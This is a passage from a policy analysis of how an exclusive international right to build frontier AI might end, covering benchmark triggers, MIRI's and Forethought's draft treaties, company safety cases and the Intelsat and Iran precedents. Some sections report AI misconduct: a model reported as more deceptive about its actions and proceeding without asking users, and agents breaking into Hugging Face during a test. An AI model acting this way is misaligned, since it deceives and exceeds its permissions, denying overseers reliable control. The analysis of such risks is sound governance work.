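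Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Mathematicians outside the project could not check FrontierMath's private problems and report the faulty ones, and Tier 4 was almost a year old when the corrections appeared.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not settled as of August 2026, so developers could not obtain the answers in advance. Lean, a program that checks proofs, marks the results. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two of the 68.

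The same model therefore scored 98 per cent on one very hard mathematics test and 3 per cent on another. Using the Erdős problems as the trigger would make the exclusive right last much longer, perhaps indefinitely, since nobody knows whether 90 per cent of them can be solved. Once a proof became public, any later model could copy it. The consortium could also solve the problems and keep the proofs to itself without anyone outside knowing.

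### Several tests together

States could require 90 per cent on several benchmarks at once, so that one faulty test could not end the right. Requiring all three benchmarks in the first table would only have delayed the end from July to September 2026, when Astra's adapter score would have met the requirement. The same few companies were improving on all three tests in the same months.

A more varied set of tests might last longer. On 17 October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and only 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the two tests measure partly different things. But if a model has to pass every test, the consortium can keep its right by failing one on purpose. If passing any one is enough, outsiders can concentrate on the easiest. An average makes both tactics less effective, but states would have to agree on how to weight each test, and revise the weights whenever one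 became saturated.

### Outside evaluators and expert judgement

Today's outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same kind of review when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

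xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation, but Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and says it publishes results however bad they are. A treaty could give evaluators public money, full access to the model and a right to publish that the consortium could not veto. This would protect them from pressure, but they would still have to decide how to score cheating and which harness to use.

Evaluators already use judgement when the scores are inadequate. METR rejected all three of its estimates and concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of existing models. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, despite the model's near-perfect score. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of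 the real world.

A treaty could follow this practice by treating benchmarks as guidelines for an expert panel, as Forethought's draft does. The experts could disregard a test with faulty answers or a score that depended on cheating. But they would have wide discretion, and the consortium and its would-be competitors would both try to influence them.

A benchmark score could still be useful for starting the panel's work, so that the panel would not have to wait for the consortium to declare AGI. If a score of, say, 50 per cent obliged the panel to examine the consortium's models, a mistaken score would lead to an unnecessary inquiry but would not open frontier development to everyone. The consortium could try to keep its scores below 50 per cent, so the treaty would also need fixed dates on which the panel had to inspect the models whatever their scores.

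## Alignment milestones as the condition: MIRI's draft treaty

A benchmark measures what AI can do, so a treaty that is meant to last until AI is safe needs a condition about safety itself. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is the clearest example. Scher and colleagues want its halt to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest four conditions for lifting it:

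- alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems in their field;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- states have created a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as measures against mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and put the conditions in their explanation of the plan. The treaty's article on duration gives it "unlimited duration" and contains no conditions for ending it.

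### Who could end the halt

Ending the halt would require amending the agreement, which only its executive council could do. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to agree unanimously. Other states could recommend an amendment, but the council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues see the unanimity rule as a protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. But the four conditions for ending the halt are only advisory as drafted, so either country could keep it going after all four were met, and the two together could lift it before the first was met.

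The council would invite all the parties to a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members hold a review every five years, and they think AI may change too fast even for a three-year interval. The conference could not end the halt. If the delegates disagreed, the halt would continue, whereas a fixed term would lapse.

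A state could withdraw by giving 12 months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. Afterwards, other states could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such demanding exit terms, and they concede that determined states may ignore them, just as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. If a consortium's founders copied these terms, a member who thought the monopoly had lasted too long could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

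### The case against a short pause

Scher and colleagues argue that because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, the agreement should be able to last for decades in case it is very hard. Leaders can lift the halt sooner if it turns out to be easier. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. They also argue that states shouldn't wait until someone has trained a dangerous model, because states would then have to control its use as well as further training.

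The argument is persuasive if leaders can easily shorten a long halt, but under the draft either of two countries can block them from doing so. The halt might also collapse early. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In that case, fear of a rival would end the halt, whether or not anyone had met the conditions.

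### Evidence for each condition

A record of solved problems is the easiest of the four to turn into a number. Suppose a treaty body listed problems in advance, such as stopping a model from lying about what it has done, and researchers solved 30 in a row. Even if the problems were all of the same kind, that record would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Researchers would need about 300 successes in a row to bring that figure down to 1 per cent.

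But superintelligence would be a different kind of problem. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Because the halt allows only weaker systems, researchers' record on them might be a poor guide to whether their methods would work on stronger ones. The treaty's technical body could judge that record, since it would test models trained within the limits. It would not be fully independent, because the council would appoint its head and could recall that person.

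A survey could measure expert consensus, but the result would depend on whom it covered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. A survey of only those 5,000 would mostly reach people whose employers want to build more powerful AI. Under an exclusive right, the consortium would employ the only people with recent experience of frontier models, so a survey could not easily exclude them or rely on their answers.

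Hired attackers can test controls on misuse, but a system that passes may soon be broken anyway, as in the trial Finke describes, where members of the public broke it within days. To check that dangerous AI could not spread, inspectors would also have to examine security wherever anyone stored the weights of a powerful model. Intelligence agencies are probably best equipped for this, though each would serve its own government.

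The fourth condition, a monitored joint project, is an odd one for ending an exclusive right because the project resembles the consortium that would hold the right. Under MIRI's plan, the project must exist before the halt ends, much as Wood would move from a general pause to a single developer. A drafter borrowing the list could use the first three conditions to end an exclusive right and the fourth to grant one.

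| Condition | How a party could hurry the finding | How a party could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of solved problems | Choose easy problems, or count a temporary fix as a solution | Add harder problems, or cut funding for safety research |
| Expert consensus | Survey people who work for would-be developers | Insist on near-unanimity |
| Controls on misuse and spread | Stop the attack test early | Treat any successful attack as a failure |
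| Monitored global project | Accept weak inspectors | Refuse to agree on a site, budget or staff |

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one way to implement the statement.

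MIRI's list requires scientists to agree that alignment methods work. The statement requires them to agree that superintelligence will be built safely, which also depends on whether developers use those methods.

MIRI's list has no equivalent of public buy-in. A comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The poll doesn't show how many of the 64 per cent would accept superintelligence once scientists had declared it safe. States could hold referendums to find out, but a wealthy consortium, or the companies it had shut out, could campaign for the result they wanted. If the treaty also required public buy-in, a lack of public consent could justify keeping the prohibition after the danger had passed.

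### Promises that companies made to themselves

AI companies have already set conditions that depend on the safety of their own systems. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI itself would have judged whether the team had succeeded, but it disbanded the team well before the four years were up.

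Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the promise, judged its own compliance and changed the terms. A consortium would have no lawful competitor to cite as a reason for changing its terms, although its members could cite a suspected secret project.

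In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI would decide how much evidence was enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic's delay had a fixed length and OpenAI's depended on evidence of alignment, but either company could change its decision without outside approval.

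### Safety cases

The safety case is a more formal kind of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments. In 2024 Anthropic published outlines of safety cases for AI and suggested that a case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

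A treaty could use that upper limit as a trigger and end the exclusive right once judges accepted a safety case putting the probability below, say, one in a million. However, a safety case covers a particular system. The UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted, refers to "a given application in a given environment". The judges would need an argument about systems that outsiders had not yet designed before they could open frontier development to everyone.

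OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models show new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

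OpenAI's rules for training AI safely, which it was still introducing when it published them, include checks on the team that wants to train a model. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

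Giving each reviewer a veto lowers the chance of approving an unsafe system but raises the chance of rejecting a safe one. Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe system and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe one.

| Rule | Chance of approving an unsafe system | Chance of rejecting a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
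| The majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |

A company that wrongly rejects a safe system loses some training time, but if a treaty used the veto rule to decide when an exclusive right ends, a wrong rejection would prolong the monopoly. The veto would also be less likely to stop an unsafe system than these figures suggest, because reviewers who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes.

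### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on internal alignment tests. She said it was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

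OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and OpenAI decided to hold the model back, so a developer that grades itself can reach an unwelcome result and act on it. But this was not a hard test of its honesty, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, a flagship less than a month old, and hoped to train later models from the same base. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, as well as a safety reason. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

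Unlike OpenAI, which lost a product when its model failed, a consortium would keep its monopoly if its models failed. It would benefit most from finding that its systems were safe enough for its own use but that nobody else could build them safely. A treaty could make this harder by requiring the consortium to open an inquiry into ending its exclusive right whenever it declared one of its frontier systems safe to deploy. Outsiders would still need the consortium's methods before the inquiry could conclude that they, too, could build such systems safely.

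OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to employee use, and another before its public release. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine the decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it also isolates its models from the internet. By its own account, then, OpenAI had not reached the kind of milestone MIRI has in mind.

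### OpenAI's proposal for the whole industry

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, proposes a similar rule for all developers. They would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could change as confidence in alignment grew. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably someone can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is narrower than alignment and probably easier to measure, but a model that is easy to monitor may still behave badly.

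OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki accepts that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

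Pachocki had made a related suggestion eight days earlier. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before they crossed each threshold. If they agreed early enough, no developer could choose the test after seeing how its model had performed. A treaty could likewise fix the test before a consortium trained its model.

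### Restrictions that slow safety research

A restriction on AI research can slow the work that would justify lifting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees using a long-running model found new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. Under a halt, researchers could not learn this way from models more powerful than those that already exist.

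MIRI's draft could also delay work on smaller models. Any training run large enough to need monitoring could use only techniques on an approved list. A researcher with a new training method that might make models more honest would first have to get it onto the list. If the method also made models much more capable, the treaty might forbid it.

Suppose alignment would take 15 years at the present pace, and the halt cut that pace in half. The work would then take 30 years, and a fixed 20-year term would expire 10 years too soon. A halt tied to an alignment milestone would last all 30 years, but the halt itself would have added 15 of them.

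States can reduce this drawback by making exceptions for safety work. MIRI's *Summary* notes that the technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes. When OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, while many other jobs stayed on hold. A treaty body could likewise handle safety researchers' applications first.

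An exclusive right avoids part of the problem, because the consortium could train and study frontier models. But it would hold nearly all the evidence about whether frontier AI was safe. If it also judged that evidence, it could end its right when its members wanted to free their own companies, or prolong it for as long as the monopoly was profitable. Under MIRI's halt, researchers would gather evidence more slowly, but no single developer would control it.

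### Automated alignment research

One reply is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, fast enough for a short pause to suffice. This was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and it is a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Scher and colleagues accept that it might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need either systems that are already aligned or a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones while keeping them under control, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely.

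If automated research worked, an indexed term could end within a few years, well before a fixed term of twenty years. MIRI's halt would probably prevent anyone from trying it, since the halt is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research. A consortium with an exclusive right could try it, but the judges would then have to assess safety research by systems whose own alignment was in doubt, and those systems might produce it faster than people could follow.

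### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are the usual answer to self-grading. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside organisations assess safety during model training and development. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the companies also staff and fund this body, it will have much the same weakness as the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI were to appoint to verify AGI.

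In MIRI's draft, officials of the technical body would test models themselves, and the United States and China could place auditors in organisations likely to break the research rules. The auditors would have a strong motive to be thorough, because each country would want to catch the other cheating. But if both countries belonged to a consortium, they would share the returns from its monopoly and might both prefer to find that AI was not yet safe for others to build.

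States outside the consortium would have the opposite interest, so a treaty could give them seats on the panel that judged the evidence. It could also adapt OpenAI's dissent report, with one author arguing that the right should end and another that it should continue. The treaty would still need a rule for a divided panel. If the right continued when the panel was split, the consortium could keep it just by preventing agreement, and if the right lapsed, the outside states could end it the same way.

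## Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first: the Intelsat for AGI draft

MIRI's four conditions could keep AI development on hold for decades, since nobody knows when researchers will meet them. Forethought's draft treaty limits the wait by adding a date. It would give one international project the right to build the most advanced AI under an interim arrangement. States would have to replace that arrangement within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, "whichever comes sooner".

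The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the draft in plain English and published it in January 2026 as an appendix to a note on international AGI projects. He calls the note work in progress, does not plan to take it further, and expects it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Since first writing it, he has grown more hesitant about an international project, partly because he thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. Some gaps in the draft may be there only because it is unfinished, but anyone who borrowed its term clause would have to fill them.

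### Members and votes

MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to chip supply. Taiwan is essential too, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other countries could buy in as ordinary members.

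Members would need the project's approval for any training run above its compute limit. The treaty cannot bind states that stay outside, so it relies on trade to get them to comply. A country that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". It would be entitled to a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade.

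| Holder | Share of equity | Does the equity carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Only if the investor is a country |

### When the interim period would end

| AGI arrives in | Deadline for new arrangements | What sets the deadline | Years the project has had AGI by then |
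|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | The trigger | 5 |
| 2038 | 2043 | The trigger | 5 |
| 2041 | 2045 | The date | 4 |
| 2044 | 2045 | The date | 1 |
| 2050, or never | 2045 | The date | 0 |

The trigger matters if AGI comes early, because without it a project that built AGI in 2030 could keep it under the interim terms for fifteen years. The 2045 date sets the deadline if AGI comes late or never, or if people can't agree that it has come. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for a similar level of AI, so they would expect the fixed date to apply. The Metaculus forecasters would expect the trigger to set a deadline in 2037.

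Both deadlines in the clause limit how long the interim arrangement can last, but neither depends on whether AI is safe, so the arrangement could end too early. If AGI arrived in 2030 and researchers needed until 2040 to make it safe, the arrangement would end in 2035, five years too soon. Taking the later of the two deadlines instead would give more time for safety research, but the arrangement would never end if AGI never arrived.

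The five years after AGI give safety researchers time to work with the actual system, which is when Bostrom expects their fastest progress. But he had in mind a pause before deployment. The project could deploy AGI during those years and go on to build superintelligence, as MacAskill expects it to eventually.

The draft defines models as "safe" if developers have tested them extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and if the models cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new biological weapon. This definition describes what the project should build, and MacAskill does not use it in the term clause. Even if he did, it would cover only the project's own models, not those that outsiders might build later.

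An early deadline is less dangerous here than under an ordinary fixed term, because the clause requires states to replace the arrangement rather than opening frontier development to everyone. They could agree to continue the monopoly for another twenty years. Whether the monopoly ends early therefore depends on what they agree to and on what happens if they can't agree.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

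The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. MacAskill notes that this is a much higher bar than some others use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an earlier report on the history of the satellite organisation, counts only cognitive tasks and ignores cost. On a literal reading of the draft's definition, an AI system that could do every office job but could not repair a roof would not be AGI, and neither would one that outperformed every scientist but cost twice as much.

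The five-year period might therefore start long after AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The project would also have some influence over when it started, since it would run the models and could decide whether to make them cheaper.

An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AI had reached the AGI threshold. The draft does not specify who judges whether a decision is necessary or who appoints the experts. Appointing them is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned would at least have been appointed by two parties with opposing interests.

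The committee might also reach its decision too late. If it found in 2036 that AGI had arrived in 2030, the deadline would have passed in 2035. A drafter could avoid this by counting the five years from the committee's finding, but then any delay in the finding would prolong the interim terms.

The committee could not push the deadline past 2045, even under influence from the United States or the project. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee refused to recognise it, the project would gain ten extra years. It would gain only two if AGI arrived in 2038, and none if it arrived after 2040. This limit on delay is the strongest argument for adding a date to a trigger, and an earlier date would strengthen it.

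### If states miss the deadline

The draft calls for definitive arrangements by the deadline but provides no consequence if states fail to agree on any. The interim treaty might continue, which is the usual rule for a treaty with no termination clause. Or it might lapse because it is only interim, and each member could then train whatever models it liked. If the treaty lapsed, it is unclear from the draft who would own the project's models.

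Under the first reading, a member that liked the interim terms could keep them by refusing to agree to anything else. Under the second, all members would face more pressure to compromise, but a failed negotiation would restart the race at a time when AI might be far more dangerous. The United States would have less to fear from a renewed race than its partners, because half the project's computing power would be on its territory.

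The voting rules also favour the United States. Amending the treaty is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The other members could never together hold more than 48 per cent, so they could not pass definitive arrangements as an amendment without American consent.

The United States might even be able to pass them alone, because equity held by companies carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent set aside for later investors, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, even if the share for countries in good standing counted. The American 52 per cent would then carry 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds.

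The body of MacAskill's note includes a safeguard against this that his draft treaty omits. A major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five other founding members, and any four could block a decision. This protects the smaller members from a settlement they dislike, but it also makes deadlock more likely, so the treaty would have an even greater need for an explicit rule for a missed deadline.

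### Five years with AGI

If AGI arrived before 2040, the project would have had it for up to five years by the deadline. MacAskill lists threats other countries could use to get the United States to join, such as withholding chip-making machines or closing their markets to American AI. Those threats might be much weaker against a country that hosted a working AGI. Forethought's 2025 report notes that the United States might stop depending on foreign chip suppliers once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

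Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. It gives this as a reason for "explicitly interim governance arrangements", so that states don't permanently decide who controls AGI before they understand it. But a project that had become a world government could ignore the deadline.

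MacAskill's plan includes some physical protection against this. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures could help enforce the deadline, since members could shut down a project that refused to negotiate.

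The draft treaty mentions neither measure. MacAskill also thinks the United States might reject the kill switches, and suggests that each founding member could instead own a share of the chips and be able to destroy that share. Because half the computing power would be on American soil, this arrangement would give the other members much less control.

### What happened to the real Intelsat

Intelsat began with an interim agreement because the United States was in a hurry. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and the government wanted to forestall a private satellite network that AT&T was planning. According to Forethought, American negotiators got favourable terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later. Everyone expected the American lead in satellite technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal if they waited.

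The 1964 agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), contains a forerunner of MacAskill's clause. It required a committee of the members to report on definitive arrangements within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and in any case by 1 January 1969. This too combined a technical milestone with a date, but everyone could see whether the milestone had been met. Satellites did not cover the globe until 1969, so the fixed date set the deadline.

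| Step | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's report | 1 January 1969 at the latest | December 1968 |
| International conference | Within three months of the report | Opened 24 February 1969 |
| Definitive arrangements in force | 1 January 1970 | 12 February 1973 |

The members met the first two targets, which each needed only one committee or government to act, but missed the third by more than three years. The first conference produced too many rival proposals and left a smaller committee to narrow them down. A second conference in early 1970 made progress on a compromise from Japan and Australia, and a working group spent the rest of that year turning it into a draft.

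Delegates approved the final text in May 1971, with 73 of the 79 member states voting in favour and none against. Nixon thanked the delegates for 27 months of work in *Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*. The agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and entered into force eighteen months later.

Intelsat's definitive arrangements took effect almost exactly four years after the first conference opened. If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035, and states negotiating at the same pace would have to start in 2031, only a year after AGI arrived. For a deadline in 2045, they would have to start in 2041, whether or not anyone had built AGI by then. MacAskill's draft sets no date for the talks to begin. It also doesn't specify whether states have "made" definitive arrangements when they agree on a text or when the text takes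 effect, which for Intelsat was 21 months later.

#### The rule for a missed deadline

The delay caused no legal crisis because the 1964 agreement was to remain in effect until the definitive one replaced it. MacAskill's draft lacks such a rule. A drafter could copy it in one sentence, but whoever benefits from the interim terms would then also benefit from delay.

In Intelsat's case that was the United States. The UK Treaty Series lists its initial share of votes as 61 per cent, and a limit on new members' shares kept it above half. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Forethought reports that American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, to make the most of their technological monopoly. This does not show that they caused the delay, since there were also many real disagreements to settle.

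The members did set one deadline with a penalty. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the definitive agreement could not enter into force more than eighteen months after it opened for signature. It first needed approval from two-thirds of the states in the interim agreement, followed by a sixty-day wait. Iran, South Korea and the Philippines completed their approval on 12 December 1972, and Argentina did so the next day. The agreement entered into force eight days before the deadline.

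If governments had missed that deadline, the interim terms would have continued and years of negotiation might have been wasted. That threat was enough to make them hurry, and it endangered no one. A treaty on AGI could set a similar deadline, provided that the ban on outside training stayed in place if states missed it and had to try again.

#### Why the United States gave way

The definitive agreement could not take effect without the United States, because it needed approval from two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the shares. Yet it greatly reduced American power by capping any one member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent and requiring COMSAT to give up its role as manager after six years. This is some evidence that a dominant member with a veto will honour a promise to renegotiate.

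The circumstances were favourable, though. The United States wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War, and it needed them to build ground stations or let others do so. It also cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and had already made those by 1971, whereas with AGI the most important decisions may come last.

The balance of power might instead shift toward the United States. Europe accepted poor interim terms in 1964 because it expected to be stronger later. If AGI increased the American lead, the other founding members would be weaker in 2035 than when they signed, so they would do better to settle the definitive terms at the start. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance grew, the United States might be less willing to give up long-term influence for speed.

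The 1971 agreement offers a partial remedy for the American veto. States could amend it with the approval of two-thirds of the members holding two-thirds of the shares, or of 85 per cent of the members regardless of their shares. Under both routes, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, an amendment became binding after ninety days on every member, including those that had not approved it. Among MacAskill's nine founding members, 85 per cent would mean eight, so the other eight could overrule the United States, although it could still leave or refuse to comply.

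#### How the monopoly ended

The interim agreement aimed at a single global system and did not allow regional ones. The definitive agreement kept that aim but let members set up separate international systems if they first consulted the others. The consultation was meant partly to prevent significant economic harm to Intelsat. The members' assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations.

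Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It gradually lost business to regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001, though no clause had set a date for these changes. Competitors could build rival systems because Intelsat's members had stopped forbidding them, whereas a ban on outside training would prevent similar competition for as long as it held. A treaty on AGI could copy Intelsat's consultation procedure for projects that wanted to exceed the compute limit, but it would need the power to refuse them, since an unsafe project could do far more harm than a commercial rival.

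### A convention before AGI

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, makes another proposal that would bring governments together earlier, at an international convention held when an "intelligence explosion" begins. He uses the term for a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the industrial revolution did. A panel of leading experts would decide when this period had begun, guided but not bound by technical benchmarks and figures for AI investment and the wider economy.

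The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once the experts announced their decision. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on issues such as further limits on AI, new weapons, space resources and protecting democracy when armies no longer need soldiers. The United States would probably still have the final say.

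He wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries' threats still matter. It should also come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting. But the treaty's deadline could fall five years after AGI, when the other members might have little leverage left.

A month is much shorter than the 27 months Intelsat's delegates needed. MacAskill expects governments and think-tanks to do much of the work beforehand, once they know a convention is coming, and says the delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time. He chose a month because he thinks the United States will be more than a month ahead of its rivals and so could stop without losing its lead. If it isn't, the plan may fail. He also accepts that the convention would come too late if AI went from the threshold to overwhelming power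 within days or weeks, though he considers that very unlikely.

A reader of the proposal objected that the experts might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had reached some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. Or the explosion might never come, and governments would neglect the dangers of gradual progress while they waited for it. The reader also suspected that some countries would promise large concessions because they never expected to have to make them, as Microsoft may have done when AGI looked remote.

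Developers would lose a month to a false alarm, and governments might take the next alarm less seriously. Never reaching the threshold would do more harm, because the proposal sets no fallback date for the delegates to meet.

Each proposal could fill a gap in the other. The treaty's fixed date could ensure that a convention took place even if the experts never declared an intelligence explosion. The convention's threshold could start the talks on definitive arrangements before the project had AGI, while its smaller members could still bargain. States would then have up to five years after AGI to finish negotiating.

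## The Iran nuclear deal: a date or an inspectors' finding

MacAskill's clause is only a proposal, but a similar one in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran has already run its full term. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Several of the restrictions were to end after a set number of years, or sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The set period passed without the IAEA making that finding.

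The agreement restrained one state and gave nobody an exclusive right to develop a technology. Iran wanted the restrictions it was inspected under to end, whereas a consortium under inspection might want its right to continue. When the Security Council endorsed the agreement, it declared that the agreement set no precedent for any other state. Still, the agreement is a rare case in which a whichever-comes-first clause reached its date with the condition still unmet.

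### The schedule

*Annex V* of the agreement, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, sets out the timetable. The agreement took effect on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. The main sanctions relief came on Implementation Day, which had no fixed date and depended on the IAEA verifying that Iran had taken specified steps at its reactor, enrichment plants and uranium stores.

Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA reported its finding, whichever was earlier. The EU would then end more of its sanctions, the US government would seek legislation to end more of its own, and Iran would ask its parliament to ratify stronger inspection powers. On Termination Day, ten years after Adoption Day, the Security Council would close the matter, unless the earlier UN sanctions had returned by then.

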